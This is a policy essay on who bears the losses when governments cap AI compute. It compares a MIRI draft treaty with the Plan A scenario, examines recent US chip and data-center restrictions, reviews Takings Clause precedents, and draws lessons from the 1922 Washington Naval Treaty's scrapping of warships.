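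Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously under Article VII. The technical body could restrict how fast chips work or how quickly they exchange data, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster links between chips than inference does. A company that had paid for very fast links would then have no use for most of their speed. If inspectors could not rule out forbidden work, the owner would have to switch off the chips.

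The income that the draft leaves to owners depends on a judgment made in August 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough for their everyday use to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Scher and colleagues warn that if developers train more dangerous models first, governments will have to control inference too. This has begun to happen. The blogger Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable model for fear that hackers and terrorists would use it, and allowed it back only after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. An owner who signed up to the MIRI agreement expecting steady income from inference could lose it to a similar ban.

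Chipmakers would lose more than existing chip owners. Factories could keep making AI chips under monitoring, but production would stop wherever monitoring was impossible. The council could also limit yearly output to replacements for old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". The total peak speed of the world's AI chips has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, which means new chips add about 160% to the existing stock each year. If the council allowed 10% growth and the replacement of 2% of the stock, output would fall by more than 90%. Sales of other advanced chips (those made with 28-nanometer technology or finer) to non-member states would also need approval.

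### What the draft offers in payment

None of the fifteen articles provides for compensating owners. The few remarks on payment are in the commentary and an appendix.

The commentary to Article V notes that the US government could take chips by eminent domain, which requires payment under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment. But the draft leaves large data centers with their owners, and whether a limit on use also counts as a taking is a separate legal question.

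The appendix describes programs to persuade owners to hand over chips or house them in monitored sites. Governments could buy chips outright, or subsidize electricity for owners who keep their chips but move them to a monitored facility. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for secret use. The electricity subsidy would be small compared with the cost of the chip. An H100 draws 700 watts, so at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, free power would save its owner about $490 a year, excluding cooling. The chip itself costs $6,250 a year when written off over five years.

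Scher and colleagues also rate how well each method would help a government round up chips in its own country. They rate storage and compensation programs very useful for clusters of 16 and 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, and give no rating for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000. The ratings measure success in finding and collecting chips, so they do not imply that small owners deserve money more than large ones. A data center with 100,000 chips uses as much power as a town and shows up in satellite images, so inspectors need no help to find it. A cluster of 64 chips in an office is easy to hide, and compensation gives its owner a reason to report it.

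The paper also suggests paying researchers who might otherwise continue banned work, and cites the center that governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. These payments and the cluster buyouts would both go to people who could hide their work or their chips. Buying out a cluster of 100 H100s would cost about $3 million, while a company that could lose $2 billion on its training fleet would get only permission to keep using it for other work.

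That permission is still worth a lot. The authors considered having governments destroy the existing chips instead, which would give other states more time to stop a violator. They decided that the extra time did not clearly justify losing today's AI services, since they think inspectors can track chips and check how owners use them. They also see the right to own and make AI chips as a reason for states to join, because the agreement would deny both to outsiders. Continued use therefore works like a side payment to states, though it costs the other members no cash.

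A state that left the agreement would forfeit that right. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either transfer all its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment to council-approved control or permanently disable them. If the United States withdrew, its companies would lose about 32 million H100-equivalents, and the draft provides no payment for them. It is doubtful that a powerful state would comply. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its program despite sanctions. They mention stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let each side permanently shut down the other's clusters, or moving important sites to third countries that could confiscate them. Either would reduce a chip's value to buyers and lenders from the day the agreement began.

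The paper concedes that its plan would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up the American lead in AI. It also says the plan would forgo useful AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. It quantifies none of these drawbacks and accepts them on the grounds that the race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

### Plan A: a ceiling that rises

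The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Its new scenario is a recommendation, in which the United States and China together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to the group's announcement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the scenario as a "wish list".

In his article on chip regulation, Alexander lists the duties that Plan A would place on owners. Chip factories, chip buyers and the data centers that house the chips would all have to register with the government and accept inspections. Anyone reselling chips would need further permission. Data centers would have to be very secure against cyberattack, and those that train AI would have to publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs and prove that they were running the code they had declared. Eventually the chips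 would carry software that let either the US or the Chinese government halt them at any time.

Alexander compares this to US regulation of addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies also register and accept inspections. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year anyway. His main estimate is that the AI chip industry would move from the middle of all industries by regulatory burden to about the 95th percentile, though a chip expert he consulted thought it was now at only the 20th. These informal guesses cover the cost of compliance but not the halt switch, which has no counterpart in a drug factory. A cloud company that promises customers computing for years could no longer be sure of delivering it, and its lenders would want to know what happens to their money if Beijing stops the machines.

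The most important question for chipmakers is how fast capacity is allowed to grow. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the scenario, nations use cap-and-trade to limit growth in compute to one doubling a year. In a cap-and-trade system, a government limits total use and issues tradable permits. Because the cap rises, nobody has to switch off a working chip. But if the stock would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year, chipmakers would sell about 38% fewer new chips in the first year of the cap and 63% fewer in the third. The scenario's economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and chip production might then grow much faster than it does now, so the lost sales could be larger.

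Plan A can let the compute ceiling rise because it suppresses the other source of AI progress, better algorithms. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement explains that the scenario does this deliberately, so that AI advances mostly through added compute. The MIRI draft would also restrict algorithms, but it would fix the size of training runs too.

Rodriguez and Cox add that the proceeds from cap-and-trade fund a citizens' dividend, because only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. This implies that governments would sell at least some permits instead of giving them all to existing owners, so part of the scarcity rent would go to the public. Suppose the ceiling raises the rent of a chip from $2 to $3 an hour. If the owner has to buy a permit, it could cost as much as the extra dollar. If chips bought before the scheme are exempt, the owner keeps the dollar, which comes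 to $8,760 a year at full use. That is more than the $6,250 annual depreciation on an H100, so the exemption could give today's owners a large gain.

Cap-and-trade could also apply to ordinary computers. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might limit it with tradable permits or require makers to redesign their chips so they could not train AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, this would not happen before the mid-2030s without an AI-driven boom.

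Leading laboratories would also lose the value of their secrets, because companies would have to publish the research behind their models, though they could keep the finished models private. Middle powers would receive a share of the world's compute in return for joining. In the scenario's forecast for 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. A firm that had spent billions to get ahead would still have working data centers but would soon have many rivals with equally good models.

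Alexander's account of the chip rules includes no compensation for factories, buyers or data centers. It also doesn't specify how much compute the United States and China would each hold, which would determine how much more American owners would give up than Chinese owners.

### Which assets lose value, and when

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already running | Inference continues; large training runs and much research stop | All uses can continue under inspection, with a halt switch |
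| New chips | Council may limit output to replacements and modest expansion | Capacity may double each year, with permits |
| Research | Banned or controlled | Slowed, and companies must publish it |
| First losses | As soon as the agreement takes effect | As the rules arrive, around 2030 |
| Who sets the limits | Technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The United States and China |

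Under the MIRI draft, owners could not adapt gradually. A training cluster a company had ordered the year before would lose its main purpose on the day the agreement took effect. Owners' only warning would be the negotiations, and an investor who took them seriously would stop buying chips until they ended. Plan A allows more time. Alexander expects it to stay outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029, and owners could cut their orders as the rules approached. They might instead rush to buy if they expected chips they already owned to be exempt from permits.

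The last row of the table is clearer for the MIRI draft than for Plan A. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half a deal because it details how governments would monitor everyone's compute but gives no procedure for making decisions. Without one, a bank that lends against a data center could not estimate how often or how sharply the ceiling might change.

One participant in the online discussion proposes a stricter variant of Plan A that would heavily restrict the supply of compute and leave algorithms mostly alone. The participant expects this to delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. The plan would shift losses toward chipmakers. Owners of existing chips would do well, because demand would keep growing while few new chips came to market.

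### Objections from politics and property

Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A assumes a president can quickly direct the private firms that own the laboratories and data centers. Congress controls legislation and spending, courts decide property claims, and states influence energy and construction. Each gives owners a chance to delay the rules or demand payment, and only Congress could approve the funds. The objection is even stronger against the MIRI draft, which allows 120 days for steps that Plan A spreads over years.

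Scher and colleagues offer a partial answer. They point out that Congress has changed domestic law to carry out international agreements before, as when it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They also note that the government already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. These precedents make it look feasible to monitor private data centers. The nuclear example gives weaker support for banning a site's main business, because resident inspectors normally monitor a plant while it operates and earns income.

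Alexander's defense is similar. He writes that the Trump administration adopted several rules in January 2026 that already go as far as parts of Plan A, such as requiring chipmakers to verify who their customers are and certify the physical security of the sites where the chips will go. But he adds that these rules were part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. A company has a reason to accept such conditions if it wants permission to export, but that reason doesn't apply to a company that already has a data center in Texas.

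Friedman considers the monitoring unready. The plan requires declarations and retrofits covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, but by its own assessment, much of the core inspection work has not started or is behind schedule. He also criticizes a proposal to put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them if the agreement broke down. He calls such sites economic hostages and expects them to become targets for seizure or sabotage in a crisis. If private companies had to build there, insurers and lenders would charge them for that risk, and a government that wanted the arrangement would probably have to bear part of the risk.

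He also doubts that the United States and China could agree on who gains. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which he expects the United States to refuse. China, in turn, would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others would also want benefits, including a share of the industry's profits. Payments to owners would not settle these disputes, which concern power between states more than the price of chips.

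The authors do not expect the plan to be adopted. Friedman reports that they individually put the chance at 3–15%, while Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20%. Friedman also reports that they estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. An owner who believed that figure would not sell restricted chips cheaply, because the chips might soon be free for any use again. A government buying them would have to pay for that chance as well as for the income the chips still earned.

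Friedman would begin with smaller steps, such as notifying the other side of certain activities, allowing limited access to declared civilian data centers, and loosening export controls in return for compliance. He wants each country to pass domestic laws that would survive a change of leader. Most of these steps would leave chips running as before, so owners would have little to claim compensation for at first. Claims would come later, if governments moved from inspecting data centers to limiting what they run.

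## AI hardware stranded by government order since 2025

No government has yet enforced a compute cap, but since 2025 American authorities have made one AI chip almost unsellable and stopped many data centers partway through approval. Some owners absorbed the loss and others asked a court to lift the restriction. None is known to have received compensation.

### Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with performance low enough to satisfy the US export rules then in force. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company that it now needed a license to sell the chip there. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold H20s and for supplies it had already agreed to buy (NVIDIA, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next quarter, according to Converge Digest.

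The $4.5 billion is roughly what the stock and supplies cost Nvidia, while the $10.5 billion of missed sales also includes its expected profit. Refunding owners' costs would therefore have covered less than half of the missed sales.

In the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Nvidia's finance chief complained that the order allowed no grace period for selling inventory and that the H20 had no market outside China. Matthew Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told Fortune (2025) that American customers would all choose something better. Nvidia could have sold the chips in the United States at a steep discount, but he thought that might take sales from its better products. Nvidia first expected to write off $5.5 billion but saved about $1 billion by reusing materials.

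The government relented within months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that it expected to receive licenses, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. On the $2.5 billion of blocked orders, that would have been $375 million. But Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and by late August Nvidia had shipped none under the new licenses. Despite what it had told investors in May, Nvidia found a customer outside China for about $650 million of H20s, which let it reverse $180 million, or 4%, of the original charge.

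Mondaq (2026) reports that in December 2025 the administration approved the sale of certain more advanced chips to customers in mainland China. President Trump wanted 25% of the revenue from these sales. The decision reopened the market to Nvidia but did little to help sell the remaining H20s, since Chinese buyers could now hope to buy a much better chip. But in 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed bills that would write the chip controls into law and require exported chips to report their location.

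Nvidia does not appear to have claimed compensation from the US government. It had good reason not to, because it needed licenses from the officials it would have been suing. The only payment the two are known to have negotiated was from Nvidia to the government.

### The export rule of November 2026

The H20 order stopped new sales but let Chinese customers keep using the chips they had. The rule the Commerce Department released on November 16, 2026 also covers some installed chips. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in third countries, and the rule requires a license when a data center outside the United States gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the data center's owner or operator needs authorization for chips it already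 has once the center begins to exceed that amount.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed used in export law. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this equals about 750 H100s. Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that officials will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users.

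If a data center in Malaysia rents 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company and cannot get a license, it can keep 750 chips in that service and must find other customers for 9,250. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, three months without new customers would cost it about $40 million. After that it might lose very little, because AI computing is scarce and customers elsewhere can use the same chips. New hardware is a bigger problem because shipments to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses, although American companies that report monthly are exempt (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

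The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the closest the United States has come to capping compute by country. Most trading partners could have bought up to 50,000 H100-equivalents until 2027, or 100,000 under an agreement with Washington (Steptoe, 2025). Approved companies based in those countries could each have bought up to 100,000 by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. The Trump administration withdrew the rule shortly before companies had to comply, so it never stranded any hardware.

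### The data center moratoria of 2026

By July 2026 at least 100 American localities had paused data center construction, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Residents objected mainly to the use of electricity and water, the noise and the cost. Like a limit on new supply, these pauses affect companies that have already bought land and signed contracts, though they have little to do with the dangers of AI.

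New York was the first state to act. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, which stopped the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for data centers that could use 50 megawatts or more. Hochul said the pause would last about a year, but the order has no end date and runs until another department finishes an environmental study, according to National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*.

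The order exempts projects whose applications the department had declared complete before July 14, projects that need only local permits, and sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a law firm briefing, adds that permits already issued by the state remain valid. The more than 130 data centers operating in New York could keep operating, and the losses fell on developers with incomplete applications.

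Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the halted projects at $10 billion. That figure probably leaves out most of the chips, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the lifetime value of a single 100-megawatt site at about $10 billion, and Governor Hochul counted 30 pending applications. WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports that a Genesee County project, which the order probably covered, was planned at 500 megawatts. The $10 billion is planned investment, most of which developers had not yet spent.

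No developer appears to have sued over the order, though Thompson Hine expected any challenge to rely on vested property rights. Politics may explain the lack of lawsuits. The state legislature had passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt threshold. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, complained in July that twelve months was far too long, but by October it supported the governor's approach over the bill, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). The state also published guidance suggesting that developers offer their host communities $50 million for a 50-megawatt site, as WKBW's *Gov. Hochul introduces 'Community Investment Framework' for AI data centers* reports, so here too the owners would pay.

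On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told regulators and ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, to approve no more data center connections until they had audited every project in the queue. Developers had asked to connect 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers, compared with the state's record demand of 91 gigawatts, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026). Most of those projects will never be built. ERCOT was about to study a first group of projects, and officials thought up to 200 gigawatts might qualify but only 65 were likely to be built by 2032, according to *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026).

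The Texas directive has no exemption for projects close to approval. Data centers already connected keep their power, and the directive may not reach projects in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region or those that generate all their own electricity. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* says no one had published a standard for passing the audit and calls this a due-process problem. Early accounts of the pause mention no lawsuit.

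Some Texas developers had money at risk when the pause began. Most large projects had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, ten days before the pause (Mondaq, *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). If a project withdrew, draft state rules would return only 20% of the security left after the developer paid the utility's costs (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). If that rule applied to this deposit, the developer of a 250-megawatt project that withdrew would lose at least $10 million of its $12.5 million. Regulators were expected to reconsider the 20% limit.

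Developers have gone to court over local bans. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters approved a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts on November 3, 2026. The real estate company Prologis, which was already building a 250-megawatt data center there, sued nine days later, claiming that the city could not apply the ban to a project it had already authorized. Prologis had spent $42.3 million, according to *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026). Scaling up Phillips-Robins and colleagues' value for a smaller site, the finished data center would be worth about $25 billion over its life, so Prologis had spent less than 0.2% of that.

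Prologis relies on vested rights, a doctrine that lets a developer finish a project under the old rules if it holds a valid permit and has spent substantial sums because of it. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that the city had issued a zoning certificate in December 2025. Permission to finish is worth far more to Prologis than a refund. The company wants the court to declare the ban unconstitutional and stop it from blocking the project, according to WVXU's *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban* (2026).

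The residents who proposed Trenton's data center ban have asked to join the case over the developer's challenge because they don't trust the city to defend the ban. WVXU's *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge* (2026) reports that officials tried to keep the measure off the ballot until the Ohio Supreme Court ordered them to hold the vote. A government that dislikes a restriction may settle with owners on generous terms, and the same could happen with a treaty cap if a later president opposed it.

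Other developers have sued local governments over moratoria, arguing that officials targeted them and denied them due process (Law360, *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*). One Michigan city replied that a one-year pause is not a final decision that a court can review (Goldberg 2026, *Mich. City Says Data Center Moratorium Suit Is Premature*).

Elsewhere, officials avoided such conflicts by protecting projects already under way. The planning commission in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, judged a data center under the old zoning rules because the developers had applied before the city changed them. In Maine, the governor vetoed a statewide moratorium because it did not exempt one project with strong local support.

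### When US law requires payment

Under the Takings Clause, courts require the government to pay when it takes possession of property or title to it, even if the public benefit is large. If it only restricts what owners may do with their property, it usually owes nothing.

The Supreme Court set the usual test for whether a regulation requires compensation in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let Penn Central build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal, which it owned. The Court considered how much the rule cost the owner, how far it upset the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. A rule that spreads burdens across many people for the public good is easier to defend than one that resembles an invasion of property. Penn Central lost, partly because it could still run the station at a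 profit. It could also transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites, much as a company under a compute cap might sell part of its quota.

Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the government must normally compensate landowners when a rule removes all economic use of their land. The Court said in the same case that owners of personal property (movable goods such as chips) should expect that new rules might make their goods worthless, at least when the goods have no profitable use except sale. The H20 stock fits that description almost exactly. Nvidia's case would also have been weak because the US government had been tightening chip controls since 2022, so the company could hardly claim a settled expectation of selling to China. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), a federal appeals court refused compensation to a gun importer after the government withdrew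 its import permits.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that seizing movable goods is a taking, just as seizing land is. The government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up. The Court acknowledged that a limit on raisin sales might have cost growers just as much without being a taking of this kind.

*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) concerned a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe. The landowners argued that the government had to pay them because they had lost all use of their land during the ban. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that the *Penn Central* test applies to temporary bans as well. New York's order has no end date, which matters because the Court suggested that a moratorium longer than a year might deserve special skepticism.

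### Training bans, shutdowns and seizures

A ban on large training runs would be a regulation, and most owners who sought compensation would probably lose under *Penn Central*. They could still use the same chips to serve customers, just as Penn Central could still run Grand Central Terminal. The government could point to public safety, and owners would struggle to argue that regulation had surprised them. WKBW reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for more safeguards, including government involvement. The best claim would come from a company whose site was built only for training and could not be used profitably for anything else.

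An order to switch chips off is a harder case, because the owner loses all income from them. The nearest precedents still favor the government. In 1942 the War Production Board closed gold mines so that miners would move to mining metals needed for the war. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court denied the mine owners compensation because the government had never taken possession of the mines. It had upheld compensation in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), where the government had taken control of a coal mine to prevent a strike.

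The closest parallel to an AI treaty comes from nuclear policy. In 1977 President Carter halted the commercial reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel, fearing that it would spread nuclear weapons. This left a private company with a nearly finished plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, that it could not open. In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court ruled that the government had not taken the plant and so owed no compensation under the Takings Clause.

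A large loss would not by itself entitle an owner to compensation. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking cut the value of one man's land from $800,000 to $60,000, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban without compensation. His 92.5% loss was larger than the 70% loss that the falling cap imposed on a new fleet of 100,000 chips.

Owners have one good reply, that chips lose value faster than land. The Tahoe landowners still had their land after 32 months, but a chip written off over five years would lose more than half its accounting value in that time. If courts took this into account, a temporary shutdown of chips would look much more like a permanent one, and *Tahoe-Sierra* would help the government less.

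Seizure is the clearest of the three. After *Horne*, the government would have to pay the chips' market value, which could differ from their value in the owner's accounts, so an owner would gain nothing by writing chips off slowly. If the government ordered the chips off and seized them a year later, it might argue that they were nearly worthless by then. Owners would answer that courts normally ignore price changes caused by the government's own project. However, the government may not have to pay for property it destroys in war. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Court held that the government owed nothing for oil facilities that the US Army had destroyed in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese.

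Under the MIRI draft, a company might also win a little money for the monitoring devices in its data center but nothing for its lost training business. *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982) held that forcing a landlord to accept even a small cable television box was a taking. Officials would argue that the monitoring devices were part of a safety inspection, which courts usually allow without payment.

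The government can therefore avoid a large bill by leaving chips with their owners and restricting their use. It could still pay the owners, but Congress would have to choose to spend the money.

### What changes under a treaty cap

A treaty would not remove the constitutional duty to pay compensation. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court refused to let an international agreement override constitutional rights. American owners could therefore bring the same claims against a treaty cap as against a purely domestic one, and would face the same unfavorable precedents.

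Their losses would be larger, however, because the restrictions since 2025 all left owners with alternatives. Nvidia reused H20 materials and found a buyer outside China. A data center in Malaysia can replace its Chinese customers, and a developer blocked in New York can build in another state, as Tech:NYC warned would happen. Under a cap that covered the United States, China and most other countries, an owner with too many chips would have few legal buyers. The first factor in *Penn Central*, the cost to the owner, would weigh more heavily in owners' favor than in any of these cases.

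A treaty cap would also be harder to reverse than the H20 restriction. The US government could reopen H20 sales by itself, so Nvidia had reason to keep its stock and wait. Lifting a treaty cap would require China's consent or withdrawal from the treaty. Courts would therefore have less reason to treat the cap as temporary, and owners would have less reason to stay on good terms with officials in the hope of a license.

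The moratoria are a poor guide to how owners would react to a falling cap. They mostly protected owners who had finished building, so the most valuable assets, working chips in powered buildings, stayed in use. Prologis went to court over $42.3 million and an unfinished site. A company ordered to switch off 100,000 new H100-equivalents would have over $3 billion at stake, and exempting existing equipment would defeat the purpose of the order.

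## Warships scrapped under the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 covered equipment that governments had already paid for. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), and the first three agreed to scrap many that they had built or begun. The United States, which had the largest building program, proposed the cuts before the others had offered anything. The MIRI draft cites the treaty as a precedent.

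### The American offer

Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes presented a plan to limit naval arms on November 12, 1921, the opening day of a conference in Washington. Under the plan, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), each navy would abandon its building program, scrap its older ships and start no new capital ships for at least ten years.

| | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Total tons | Tons kept |
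|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 845,740 | 500,650 |
| Britain | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 583,375 | 604,450 |
| Japan | 7 (289,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 448,928 | 299,700 |

The sacrifices were less alike than these totals suggest. Britain had not started building its four new ships and had already scrapped some of the 19 old ones. Two of Japan's seven new ships were only stocks of material, and the eight others it was to drop existed only on paper. All 15 American ships were under construction. Hughes said the United States had spent more than $330 million on them and that some were 60% to over 80% complete.

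The usual count of 66 ships is doubtful. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) counts the four unbuilt British ships among the 66, but the ships in the table total 70 with those four and 66 without them. Parties to a compute cap would have the same reason to claim credit for data centers they had only announced.

### Why the United States accepted the loss

If the United States had finished all 15 ships, its modern fleet would have reached about 1.12 million tons. Britain would have had about 776,000 tons even if it had built its four. Hughes was therefore offering to give up a lead the United States could expect within a few years.

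Congress might never have paid for that lead, because voters wanted lower spending after the First World War and the Republican majority favored disarmament. *Ship Building 1921-23* argues that Congress was unlikely to fund even the program it had approved in 1916, so Hughes traded the program away in negotiations meant to contain Japan.

The government could not recover the $330 million by finishing the ships, so the relevant factors were the cost of completion and the value of the finished fleet. The cost can be roughly estimated from press reports in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*, which put the price of a new British battleship in 1922 at about $40 million and noted that the same sum would buy less in an American yard. At $40 million each, the 15 ships would have cost $600 million, so finishing them would have taken about $270 million more, plus the cost of crews and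 fuel for years afterward.

Hughes argued that the finished ships would also have been worth less than they seemed, because rivals would build others to match them. He told the delegates that "the effort to escape sacrifices is futile" and that no naval power should have to make them alone.

In return, the United States gained formal parity with Britain. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets long-term limits of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The US Navy seems to have accepted the bargain. *Naval Armaments*, a newspaper report from December 1922, says Navy Secretary Edwin Denby declared his department satisfied with the ratio, although he wanted more cruisers, submarines and aircraft. Exact parity was still years away. The Baltimore Sun,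 in the same collection of press reports, calculated that Britain would at first have 20 ships to America's 18, and that the fleets would be equal only after both countries had replaced their older ships.

The offer cost less than the $330 million suggests, but the other countries valued it only while they believed the United States might finish the ships. Work on the American hulls seems to have continued during the talks, since a director of the Sheffield steelmaker John Brown complained in 1922 that Britain had stopped work on its new ships while America and Japan kept building. JFK+50's *In Anticipation of Naval Treaty Ratification* (2022) reports that Denby suspended work on 14 ships on February 8, 1922, two days after the signing. The Senate had not yet approved the treaty, which took effect only in August 1923.

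### How the parties reduced the waste

Japan objected to scrapping the battleship Mutsu. Hughes's plan listed her as launched but not finished, while the Japanese said she had entered service a few weeks earlier. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), schoolchildren's donations had paid for much of her, and the Japanese delegates feared that scrapping her would hurt public morale. Japan kept the Mutsu and gave up an older battleship, the Settsu, so it still had ten capital ships.

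The United States and Britain asked for exceptions in return. The United States completed the Colorado and the West Virginia, both more than 90% finished, and then scrapped two 12-year-old battleships. Britain had no modern ships under construction, so the treaty let it build two new ones of up to 35,000 tons each in exchange for scrapping four older ones. The new ships cost British taxpayers about $40 million each but gave British shipyards some work.

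Being close to completion did not always save a ship. *Between the Wars*, a history of the New York Shipbuilding yard in New Jersey, reports that the yard finished the Colorado but lost her nearly complete sister ship, the Washington. The treaty allowed the United States two exceptions to offset Japan's Mutsu, and a third would have upset the balance.

Article IX let each country convert two hulls into aircraft carriers "in order to effect economy". These could reach 33,000 tons each, above the normal carrier limit of 27,000. The United States converted the battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga, which could together take up nearly half of its 135,000-ton carrier allowance. The clause thus moved spending from battlecruisers to carriers. A U.S. Navy history page calls the incentive to convert hulls a perhaps unintended consequence of the rules.

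The United States completed two of the 15 new hulls, converted two and scrapped the other 11, so it did not lose the whole $330 million. It also sold what it scrapped. According to Time magazine, the Navy had reported the American scrapping and sales to the State Department by early 1925, 18 months after the treaty took effect.

The replacement schedule limited the losses on older ships. A country could replace a capital ship 20 years after its completion and begin building the successor after 17. With some exceptions, including French and Italian ships that could be started in 1927, no country could begin a replacement before November 1931. Shipyards and steelmakers therefore knew roughly when orders would return, but neither the MIRI draft nor Plan A gives chipmakers that information.

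The treaty did not provide for payments between governments or to private firms. But the three main powers also agreed not to fortify many of their Pacific possessions any further, which made a smaller fleet easier for Japan to accept and may have served as non-monetary compensation.

### What the builders received

In a July 1922 deficiency act, Congress set aside $5 million for the "scrapping of naval vessels" (U.S. Congress, 1922). The money was for looking after the suspended ships, storing and listing their materials, and paying "toward" the bills of subcontractors who had already finished parts. The $5 million was about 1.5% of what the government had spent on the hulls. The Navy Department asked that "subcontractors" be read to include firms selling directly to government yards, according to an entry in the Monthly Catalog of federal publications.

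The item pays for finished material. It includes no figure for the profit that suppliers had expected from the rest of their orders, or for settling the main contracts with private shipyards, so $5 million is not the full cost of cancellation. A yard with a contract could at least bill the government for its work, but the owner of a chip fleet under a compute cap would have no such contract.

British firms had a harder time. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, ordered armor for four new battlecruisers in October 1921 and suspended the work in November. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* follows several steelmakers through this period. John Brown lost an order for 9,700 tons of armor that would have kept its plant busy for two years. Cammell Laird dropped a £250,000 modernization plan a month after proposing it. Its chairman had said in 1920 that the company's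 armor equipment was "useless for any other purpose". Beardmore, a Scottish firm, carried out £11,000 of its £4.2 million of orders.

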